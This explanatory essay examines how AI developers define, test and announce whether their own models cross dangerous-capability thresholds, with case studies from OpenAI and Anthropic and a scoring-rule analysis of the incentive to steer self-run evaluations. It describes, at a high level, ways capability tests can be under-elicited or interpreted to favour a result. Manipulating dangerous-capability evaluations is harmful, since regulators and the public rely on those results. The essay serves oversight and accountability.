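# When AI developers run the tests that settle their own capability forecasts

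## What developers forecast and who decides whether they were right

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which are policy documents describing the levels of dangerous ability their models might reach and the precautions planned at each level. Some of these companies also forecast when their models will reach those levels. The developer usually defines each level, builds the test for it, runs the test on its own model and announces the result. So when a forecast matches the outcome, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the developer foresaw the outcome or shaped it.

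### Thresholds and the tests for them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches one such threshold when it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches a higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, to develop a novel weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

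OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity when it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

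A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has an ability of this kind. Letting people try to build a weapon with a model's help would be too dangerous, so evaluators rely on stand-ins. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists some common ones: question sets on virology and laboratory protocols for biology, and benchmarks of hacking tasks for cyber. METR warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto the capacity for real-world harm. The template's sample cyber threshold is crossed when a model can solve, half the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This is much easier to check than "removes bottlenecks", but it is also narrower.

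### Forecasts and scores

A capability forecast is a stated probability, date or date range for a model reaching a capability threshold. Resolution is the decision about whether the forecast event happened, and the resolver is whoever makes that decision.

A shopkeeper might forecast on Thursday that there is an 80% chance of at least one millimetre of rain in her town on Saturday. She and her friends agree beforehand to use the national weather service's gauge to decide whether that much rain fell. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The most common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The shopkeeper scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecaster who always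 says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If the shopkeeper believes the probability is 80% and announces *q*, her expected score is 0.8(1 − *q*)² + 0.2*q*². This is lowest, and therefore best, at *q* = 0.8, where it equals 0.16. Announcing certainty would raise it to 0.20, and hedging at 50% would raise it to 0.25.

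Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the shopkeeper gives an 80% chance of rain on fifty days and the gauge shows rain on forty of them, she is well calibrated at that level. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. His average Brier score is 0.21.

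This arithmetic assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. That is true of the shopkeeper, who has no access to the gauge, and a millimetre of rain is unambiguous. Most capability forecasts, however, are self-resolved, meaning that their resolution depends on tests or judgements the forecaster controls. The formula still produces a score for these forecasts, but honesty is no longer guaranteed to minimise the expected score.

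### The estimates that the EU Code asks for

Developers sometimes volunteer capability forecasts, and in the European Union a code of practice routinely asks for them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, dated 10 July 2025, is voluntary. AI companies can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have both confirmed it as adequate for that purpose. The relevant chapter, on safety and security, is reproduced online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* and covers only providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting say they assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

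A "systemic risk tier" in the Code is roughly what developers call a capability threshold. Each signatory sets its own tiers, but they must be measurable and defined in terms of what models can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Signatories must always set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. So for each of these risks, there should always be an open question about whether the model will reach a further tier.

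Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), requires the signatory's framework to include a forecast for every risk that has tiers. The signatory must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. For example, a company whose best model is in the second of three cyber tiers must estimate when it will have one in the third. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and it may draw on aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates produced with other providers. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

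Whether a developer gives a range or a distribution affects how outsiders can score the forecast. METR's template asks for the dates by which the developer sees a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of exceeding its current tier. If a developer answered 4, 10 and 30 months, an outsider could take the 50% probability of a crossing within 10 months and compute a Brier score once the 10 months were up. The Measure equally allows a range such as "some time in the next one to two years", which can't be given a Brier score because it has no probability attached.

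The event being forecast is also somewhat loosely defined. The signatory estimates when it will *have* a model above its current highest tier, and a company can have a model for months before anyone outside hears of it. The date when the company crossed that tier, if there is a single date, is in its own records.

None of the Code's ten commitments provides for scoring these estimates. Signatories promise best efforts to gather information relevant to the estimates by monitoring their models after release. They must also reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate, and must log every change with a version number and a date. The reassessment covers whether the framework's processes are appropriate and whether the company has followed them, but it includes no step for comparing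 last year's estimate with what happened. The closest provision concerns safety margins, the allowance for error that a signatory builds in when it judges a risk acceptable. The Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties that the margin should reflect. That phrase concerns risk assessments in general, and a company could reasonably read it as either including or excluding its timeline estimates.

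The Code also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the estimates. The EU's AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, gets unredacted access to each framework within five business days of the company confirming it. The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, with removals to protect sensitive commercial information. An estimate can therefore comply fully with the Code without any outside forecaster knowing what it is.

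The natural place to look for a published timeline estimate is the companies' compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for all four of the Code's mandatory risks, and OpenAI (2026) presented it in May as an explanation of how its practices fit both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which also contains a system of tiers. Anthropic uses it for SB 53 and other regulation. METR's template is sometimes the easiest version to find, but it describes a hypothetical developer and its percentiles are blank. Publication is largely at the company's discretion, so the lack of a published estimate doesn't mean the company never made one.

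There also seems to be little guidance on how to produce the estimates. Signatories meet the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, which discussed aggregate forecasts in March 2026. Aggregate forecasts would be harder for any one company to skew, but each company would still determine whether its own model had crossed its own tier. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary of the 17 July meeting, covers the monitoring of models after release, clauses that let a developer take more risk because competitors do, and copyright. It does not mention forecasts, and no public guidance on the estimates appears to have followed.

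### Who makes the determination today

The Code leaves the decision with the signatory, which applies its own criteria to its own model. The companies' frameworks do the same.

Anthropic's policy, in version 3.4 of July 2026, is the most explicit. Internal subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a report, in which Anthropic discusses whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, learn of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

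Anthropic commits to outside review in some circumstances, but its own judgment partly determines when that review is required. Review is mandatory when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, and a model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The Trust can also request a review. In the same document, Anthropic argues that third parties governing all the leading developers would be the best way to decide whose safety arguments are adequate, but its position is roughly that no such arrangement exists yet.

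At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards. The group only advises, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out, and others in the company make the final decision. These rules may not last long. The framework's second version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it by August.

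Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 3.0, dated September 2025. Google, not an outside body, decided whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its biological threshold. METR records that the company determined the model may have done so.

### Where the developer's choices enter

A developer can affect whether its own forecast is judged correct when it words the threshold, designs the test, runs it or interprets the result. None of these requires bad faith. Someone has to make each of these choices, and at present it is nearly always the developer that made the forecast.

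Much of the wording of developers' capability thresholds is loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cyber "pretty vague" and objects that it depends on automation, when models might make human attackers far more effective well before they automate anything. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more detailed but still requires judgement. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Two careful people could disagree about whether a given year met that test. The wording also changes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most revisions presumably left most thresholds alone, but a forecast made under one version may come due under another. Unless the forecaster said which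 version applies, whoever resolves the forecast has to choose.

Next, someone has to turn the wording into a test by choosing the tasks, the human comparison group and the pass mark. Anthropic says it cannot yet say in highly specific detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. That is probably an accurate account of the science, but it means that people forecasting today don't know what the test will be, and the company that will choose it is also one of the forecasters.

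Running the test includes everything done to get a score from a fixed set of tasks. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The harness is the software around the model during the test, which gives it tools, memory and instructions. If either is weak, a capable model can look incapable. A version trained to refuse dangerous requests can also look incapable, since it may score badly on a weapons questionnaire even if it could answer most of the questions. Under the Code, signatories should give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Running the test also includes choosing when to do it. METR's template suggests light tests at every doubling of effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. A company that tests less often will tend to find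 out later that its model has crossed a capability threshold, which matters a good deal when the forecast was a date.

The last step is interpreting the result, which is often ambiguous near a threshold. According to METR, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all determined that their models *may* have reached the biological threshold, and they applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) similarly reported "preliminary evidence" that its then unreleased model Astra may meet the Critical threshold for cyber. This seems sensible as safety policy, but it makes forecasts awkward to resolve because "may have reached" is neither a yes nor a no. A forecast that gave a model a 30% chance of reaching the threshold by a given date would score 0.49 if the resolver counts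 a precautionary finding as a crossing, but 0.09 if the resolver requires a demonstrated one.

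## How developers' forecasts have been settled so far

Few AI developers have forecast their own models' abilities in public. OpenAI seems to have made most of the forecasts that have since come due, and it settled them itself. Anthropic published some estimates with explicit probabilities in 2024, but nobody has settled them. Outside forecasters have also begun to forecast when a developer will announce that a model has reached a threshold, and the developer decides when to make that announcement.

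### OpenAI's automated research intern

The forecast with the clearest deadline was about a milestone OpenAI set for itself, separate from the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

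It is hard to tell how confident OpenAI was. In a post on X, Altman described both dates as internal goals that the company might totally fail to meet. A writer at The Information described a firmer claim, a "very specific prediction" from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki that OpenAI expected to have such systems by those dates. Nobody gave a probability. If the forecast comes true, an outsider who reads "plausible" as 40% would give it a Brier score of 0.36, while one who reads "expects" as 80% would give it 0.04.

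Both the event and its probability were unclear. Altman's post described an intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that AI models run on. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, an account of the livestream, Pachocki described the intern level as significantly accelerating researchers' work through massive computation. By March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) was describing a system that handles tasks that would take a person a few days. A system could easily meet one of these descriptions and fail another. For example, an agent might complete a three-day task on modest hardware without speeding up research as a whole very much.

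OpenAI announced success on 6 September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This definition is close to the March description, but it leaves out the GPUs and doesn't require any particular speedup in research.

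OpenAI does not appear to have published a pass rule before the announcement, and the announcement does not include one. A pass rule would specify which tasks count, how often the system must succeed and how much help it may have. The March description did give a task length six months before the deadline, but "can carry out" few-day tasks could describe a system that completes one in twenty of them or one that completes nineteen in twenty.

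Most of OpenAI's published measurements are of how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by usage, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Across the research organisation, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its computing supply had also grown significantly. These figures show heavy use, but they give outsiders little evidence of whether the agents can do an intern's work. OpenAI similarly warns that counts of code are easy to gather and hard to interpret.

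The success rate on tasks researchers gave the agents is much closer to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, grouped the tasks by how long a human would need, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a human had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

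This does not establish that OpenAI missed its goal, since the definition includes the words "under human direction" and human interns need help too. More importantly, the intervention figure covers tasks of a working day at most, while the definition extends to tasks of a few days. OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they probably needed more help on the longer ones. How much help is too much for an "automated" intern is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI made that judgement itself. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics".

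The intern was a company goal as well as a forecast. Engadget reports that Altman called the two milestones the "core thrust of our research program", so OpenAI was predicting the results of its own effort. There is nothing wrong with that. A builder who says the roof will be on by June is also making both a forecast and a promise. If he meets the date, the client learns something about his diligence as well as his foresight, and can at least check the result by looking at the roof.

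The forecast of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 may be even harder to settle. In TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman says the goal is to have a true automated AI researcher "and define what that means", so the definition is part of what OpenAI plans to deliver by the deadline. Kahn reasonably takes the term to mean a system that sets its own research questions and runs experiments with less human input, but OpenAI could choose a different definition.

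### High capability in biology

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, appears to contain the company's first public forecast that a model would cross a capability threshold under its current framework. The company expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training and enable them to create biological or chemical threats. It gave no date, probability or model name. Executives also gave reporters this forecast that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

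About a month later, in July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks, and decided to treat it as High in biology. In the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Boaz Barak likewise said publicly that "we can't say for sure", but he believed that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible.

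The test results in OpenAI's card were mixed:

- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models.
- On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier model but below the median of 19 PhD scientists. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for its o3 model on these questions, just above the scientists' median of 42%, and revised that figure down after further work to remove contamination, which here means answers the model could look up.
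- SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found the agent roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that rewarded retrieving and combining many sources. On ten literature-search questions that o3 typically got wrong, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5.
- Seven invited experts spent three to five hours each with a version trained not to refuse. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills.

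The threshold concerns novices, so the experts' view is, if anything, evidence that the model had not crossed it. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that a series of small improvements could together move a model over the threshold. That seems a sensible basis for switching on safeguards, but it means that no particular test result settled the forecast.

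The forecast was probably easier to make than it looks. OpenAI runs its preparedness tests while models are still in training, so by mid-June it may well have had early results for the agent it released in July. Some of what looks like foresight may therefore have been knowledge of those results.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have confirmed the biology designation since then. For GPT-5 in August 2025, it again wrote that it lacked definitive evidence and was taking a precautionary approach. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February, the company was still "treating" its newest model as High in biology. The human baseline OpenAI reported for what appears to be the same set of 350 virology questions also changed, from a human average of 40% in July 2025 to an expert median of 22.1% in February 2026.

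The June forecast came true within about a month if being "treated as High" counts, but the wait was at least eight months if a model must have the ability described in the threshold.

### High capability in cybersecurity

The cyber forecast followed in November 2025, with a programming model called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI judged that the model did not reach High in cybersecurity but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It repeated the forecast in the card for the next Codex model, GPT-5.2-Codex. "Near future" is better than no date, since a five-year wait would clearly have made the forecast wrong, but it is unclear whether a one-year wait would have.

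In December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gave some of the reasoning. The company cited capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. Scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI was therefore planning as though each new model could reach High.

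On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber. This time it had something like a test, based on past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. OpenAI had concluded that each incident required three skills, and it matched a benchmark to each skill. Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges tested finding and exploiting flaws. CVE-Bench, a public set of real vulnerabilities in web applications, tested consistency. Cyber Range, an in-house simulated network, tested running an attack from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three.

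However, OpenAI regards excelling on all three benchmarks as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Failing one would have shown that the model was below the threshold, but passing all three meant only that OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model had crossed it. OpenAI didn't treat a pass as conclusive, partly because the challenges lacked the active defenders and messy detail of a real network. Given the remaining doubt, it treated the model as High as a precaution.

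OpenAI also changed the benchmarks. In July 2025 it replaced its capture-the-flag set with a harder one, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. It then added scenarios to Cyber Range in August and November 2025, and for the GPT-5.3-Codex card in February. These changes probably improved the tests, but part of the test that settled the November forecast wasn't in the published evaluation when OpenAI made the forecast.

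OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but not its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, although the two models performed similarly on the two benchmarks that are easiest to compare. They matched on capture-the-flag, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench, where technical problems limited OpenAI to 34 of the 40 challenges. OpenAI had earlier judged that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the operational consistency needed for High, and it uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency. Cyber Range may have separated the models more clearly.

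OpenAI's descriptions of the event also varied, so two people on opposite sides of a bet about whether it would say a model had reached High could each have quoted it in support. In December, OpenAI said High included models that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The February card used the framework's definition, which requires removing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, and a model could assist with an intrusion without doing that. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day of the release, Altman wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits" High. The company's blog post said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

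### The Critical designation of Astra

Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from internal evaluations and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported this as the first such determination.

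None of these statements was much of a forecast. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a date or a probability for reaching Critical, and "cannot rule out" fits almost any probability above zero. The episode matters because it would have settled anyone else's forecast about Critical, and because OpenAI published more direct evidence than it had for either High designation.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built an internal version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maintainers don't yet know about. In expert-led assessments, it escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. It also went from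 an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

A model meets the Critical threshold if it can develop working exploits for zero-day flaws of every severity, without human intervention, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's summary of Astra's abilities follows the first condition but softens the requirement of no human intervention to "without a person guiding each step". The post describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, plus the work on V8. Specialists could disagree about whether this amounts to "many" systems and whether the expert-led tests count as free of human intervention. Most would probably accept the designation, but as a judgement, because OpenAI had not published beforehand how many systems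 or how much independence would be enough.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in the two cyber cases. In February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High at launch because it could not rule out High. In August, when it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it tightened controls on the model and paused work that didn't meet them, but it didn't designate the model as Critical until 25 days later, after more testing. That difference would have decided the answer to a question such as "Will OpenAI designate a model as Critical by 31 August 2026?"

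### Anthropic's estimates from 2024

Anthropic's estimates included numbers, unlike OpenAI's forecasts. In its 2024 report on testing the Claude 3 models, Anthropic wrote that its teams had informally estimated the chance that the model would cross its warning lines with three more months of elicitation improvements and no additional pretraining (the main stage of a model's training). They put the chance at roughly 30% for autonomous replication (the ability to survive and spread without human help), 30% for at least one line for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyber.

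Anthropic called these warning lines "yellow lines". If a model crossed one, the company could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. It then had to pause training and deployment until it had stronger safeguards or new tests showed that the model was still below the real threshold. The yellow line for autonomy was based on five tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it crossed the line if it passed 50% of the tasks, which in practice meant three of the five.

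An outsider could seemingly score these forecasts. If the model had stayed below every threshold, the three estimates would have received Brier scores of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.0025. If it had crossed the autonomy threshold, the autonomy estimate would have scored 0.49.

But the estimates were conditional on someone at Anthropic spending three months improving elicitation on the same model, with no further pretraining, and then repeating the same tests. Nobody seems to have done this, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published such a result. It would have had little reason to do the work once it had newer models to test.

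The people who made the estimates may have been forecasting different events. The report refers to Anthropic's "current" yellow line for autonomy. One employee who contributed estimates later said that their own predictions allowed for whatever lines the company would develop for the next round of testing, but that colleagues might have been thinking of the existing ones. If so, the published 30% combines forecasts of two different events.

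Anthropic replaced its autonomy threshold when it rewrote its policy in October 2024. It had warned in the original report that the thresholds would probably change, and it had moved its autonomy testing away from the placeholder tasks before the rewrite. The new threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or to cause a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling, which the company put at around 1000-fold in a year. Passing three of the five old tasks would not show either ability. Critics objected that Anthropic had swapped a precise threshold for a vague one. Defenders replied, with some justification, that the old policy had described the tasks as examples that would almost certainly change, so the threshold had never been as precise as it looked.

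The same employee said these numbers were meant to guide research priorities, such as whether to build harder tests. Anthropic did not produce them to be scored. When a reader asked how high the probability would have to be before Anthropic acted as if the model had crossed the threshold, the employee replied that tying a pause to the estimates would risk distorting them.

### Questions that resolve on a developer's report

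Outside forecasters get around vague thresholds by predicting when the developer will report a crossing. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions from its users, opened two such questions in July 2025. In Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), users forecast when OpenAI will report High and Critical levels in AI self-improvement. At the start of October 2025, the combined estimate from 42 forecasters was April 2029 for High and October 2032 for Critical. The equivalent question on Anthropic's thresholds for automating AI research, Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), had only two forecasters by mid-November 2025. Their estimates were August 2027 for Level 4 and February 2028 for Level 5. All of these estimates are now old.

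With this wording, Metaculus doesn't have to judge whether a model is dangerous, because someone only has to check whether a report exists. But forecasters must predict the company's testing schedule, caution and choice of words as well as the model's ability. A forecaster could be right about the technology and still lose because the company tested late.

The OpenAI question also shows that a developer's milestones can be only loosely related to its thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI judged that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-5.6 Luna reached High in AI self-improvement. The following month it announced its automated research intern. The announcement did not amount to a report that a model had reached High, even though an intern that speeds up AI research seems relevant to a self-improvement threshold.

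Precautionary designations would also make these questions harder to resolve. If OpenAI treated a model as High in self-improvement without definitive evidence, as it did in biology and cyber, Metaculus would have to decide whether OpenAI had "reported" that the model "achieved" the level. For the Anthropic question, a resolver may first need to match the numbered levels to thresholds that now have different names and definitions, because Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the question opened.

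FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, a machine-written forecast, has a broad condition to allow for renaming. ASL-4 was Anthropic's label for its next level of safeguards. The question resolves as yes if, before 21 May 2027, Anthropic either formally states that a model has crossed any of three next-tier thresholds or activates equivalent safeguards. FutureSearch gives this a 78% chance.

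Much of that 78% seems to depend on paperwork. FutureSearch thinks the most likely way for the question to resolve yes is that Anthropic activates safeguards. It relies on the timing of security measures Anthropic plans for January 2027 and of a risk report due around February. The main risks it lists include procedural delay and the chance that managers will describe new safeguards as generic "policy updates". In a November 2026 stock-market filing, Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI research, but FutureSearch argues that this doesn't count because the statement is about the company as a whole and names no model. An excellent record on questions like this one would show that a forecaster can predict Anthropic's announcements, which is useful to know, but not that they can predict what the models can do.

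### The cases sorted

A forecast counts as resolved by a stated test only if the tasks and pass mark were public before the result and were enough to decide it. None of the cases meets this standard. GPT-5.3-Codex came closest, but passing OpenAI's benchmarks was not enough to classify a model as High.

| Category | Case | What the forecaster stated in advance | What settled it, or would |
|---|---|---|---|
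| Resolved by a stated test | None | | |
| Resolved by judgement | OpenAI's research intern by September 2026 | A month and a loose description, with no probability or pass rule | OpenAI's reading of its own usage data |
| Resolved by judgement | OpenAI models reaching High in biology | No date, probability or model | A precautionary decision in July 2025 |
| Resolved by judgement | OpenAI models reaching High in cyber | "In the near future" | Three benchmarks that could rule High out but not confirm it, then a precautionary decision in February 2026 |
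| Resolved by judgement | Astra and Critical in cyber | "Cannot rule out", with no probability | OpenAI's reading of benchmarks and expert-led attacks |
| Unresolvable | Anthropic's 30%, 30% and 5% estimates | Probabilities, conditional on three months of further elicitation | Nothing, since no repeat of the tests appears to exist and the autonomy line has gone |
| Open, and dependent on the developer's judgement | Metaculus on OpenAI and Metaculus on Anthropic | Estimated dates for each level | A report by the developer |
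| Open, and dependent on the developer's judgement | FutureSearch on Anthropic | 78% by 21 May 2027 | A formal statement about a model, or the activation of safeguards |

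## What happens to a score when the forecaster can affect the outcome

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that McCarthy explicitly assumed in a 1956 paper that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it.

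Rain had a weight of 0.8 in the shopkeeper's expected score, whatever she announced. If she could seed the clouds, she could change that weight too, and her best plan might be to announce 100% and make sure it rained.

### When it pays to push the result

Suppose a developer announces a probability *p* that its model will reach a capability threshold by some date. Under the Brier score, it gets *p*² if the test finds that the model has not reached the threshold and (1 − *p*)² if it finds that the model has. Lower scores are better, so "not reached" beats "reached" by

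(1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*.

A developer that forecast a 20% chance of "reached" scores 0.04 if the result is "not reached" and 0.64 if it is "reached", a gap of 0.60. At 50% there is no gap. Above 50% the gap is negative, so the developer gets a better score if the result is "reached".

The developer will also have motives that have nothing to do with the score. Let *w* be what one Brier point is worth to the developer, whether in prize money, reputation or a regulator's good opinion. Let *b* be the outside benefit of a "not reached" result, and let *c* be the cost of influencing the test, including the risk that someone finds out. If the test is heading for "reached" and the developer can change that, pushing the result down pays when

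*w*(1 − 2*p*) + *b* > *c*.

For example, suppose *w* is $10 million and *c* is $8 million. After a forecast of 20%, the score contributes $6 million to the left-hand side. That isn't enough to justify interfering, but an outside benefit of $3 million would raise the total to $9 million, which is more than *c*. If interfering had only an 80% chance of working, its expected value would drop to $7.2 million and the developer would leave the test alone.

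A developer could push the outcome without committing fraud, for example by deciding not to spend another week improving the harness after the model narrowly fails. The developer might have a good reason for that decision. The inequality describes only which outcome the incentives favor.

The outside benefit is probably positive for many thresholds, because crossing one brings costly safeguards and may delay a release. A developer could therefore have reason to push the result down even if nobody scored its forecasts (*w* = 0), since *b* can still exceed *c*.

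Commercial motives can also favour "reached", in which case *b* is negative. OpenAI's announcement of its research intern, for instance, was good news for the company. A developer might also want customers or investors to see its model as unusually capable. Pushing a result up pays when

*w*(2*p* − 1) − *b* > *c*.

With the same *w* and *c*, a developer that forecast 80% and would gain 3 if the result were "reached" has a total incentive of 9 to push the result up.

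The score and the commercial motive can also conflict. A developer that forecast 80% but would gain 3 from a "not reached" result would lose 6 on its score by pushing the result down, so it is better off leaving the test alone. Scoring helps in this case, but the developer chose the 80% itself. If it knew that it would want a "not reached" result, it could have announced a lower number.

The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, creates a stronger incentive to affect the outcome after a confident forecast. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. If the forecaster gave an event probability *p*, the score when the event happens minus the score when it doesn't is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

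| Forecast that the model will reach the threshold | Brier advantage of "not reached" | Logarithmic advantage of "not reached" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.60 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 2.94 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.60 |

The two columns use different units, so the useful comparison is how fast each one grows. Lowering the forecast from 20% to 1% raises the Brier advantage by about 63% but more than triples the logarithmic one. The Brier advantage cannot exceed one point, while the logarithmic advantage has no upper limit. People often like the logarithmic score because it punishes confident mistakes severely, but that also gives a forecaster who controls the test a large incentive to keep the result from contradicting the forecast.

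### A calibrated forecast of a steered test

The inequality treats the forecast as fixed, but a developer can also plan its forecast and its later behaviour together. Let *q* be the probability that a neutral test would find the threshold reached, and let *m* be the share of cases in which the developer can decide the result. In the remaining cases, the neutral result stands. For simplicity, assume that interfering has no downside for the developer and that whether it can decide the result is independent of what the neutral test would find.

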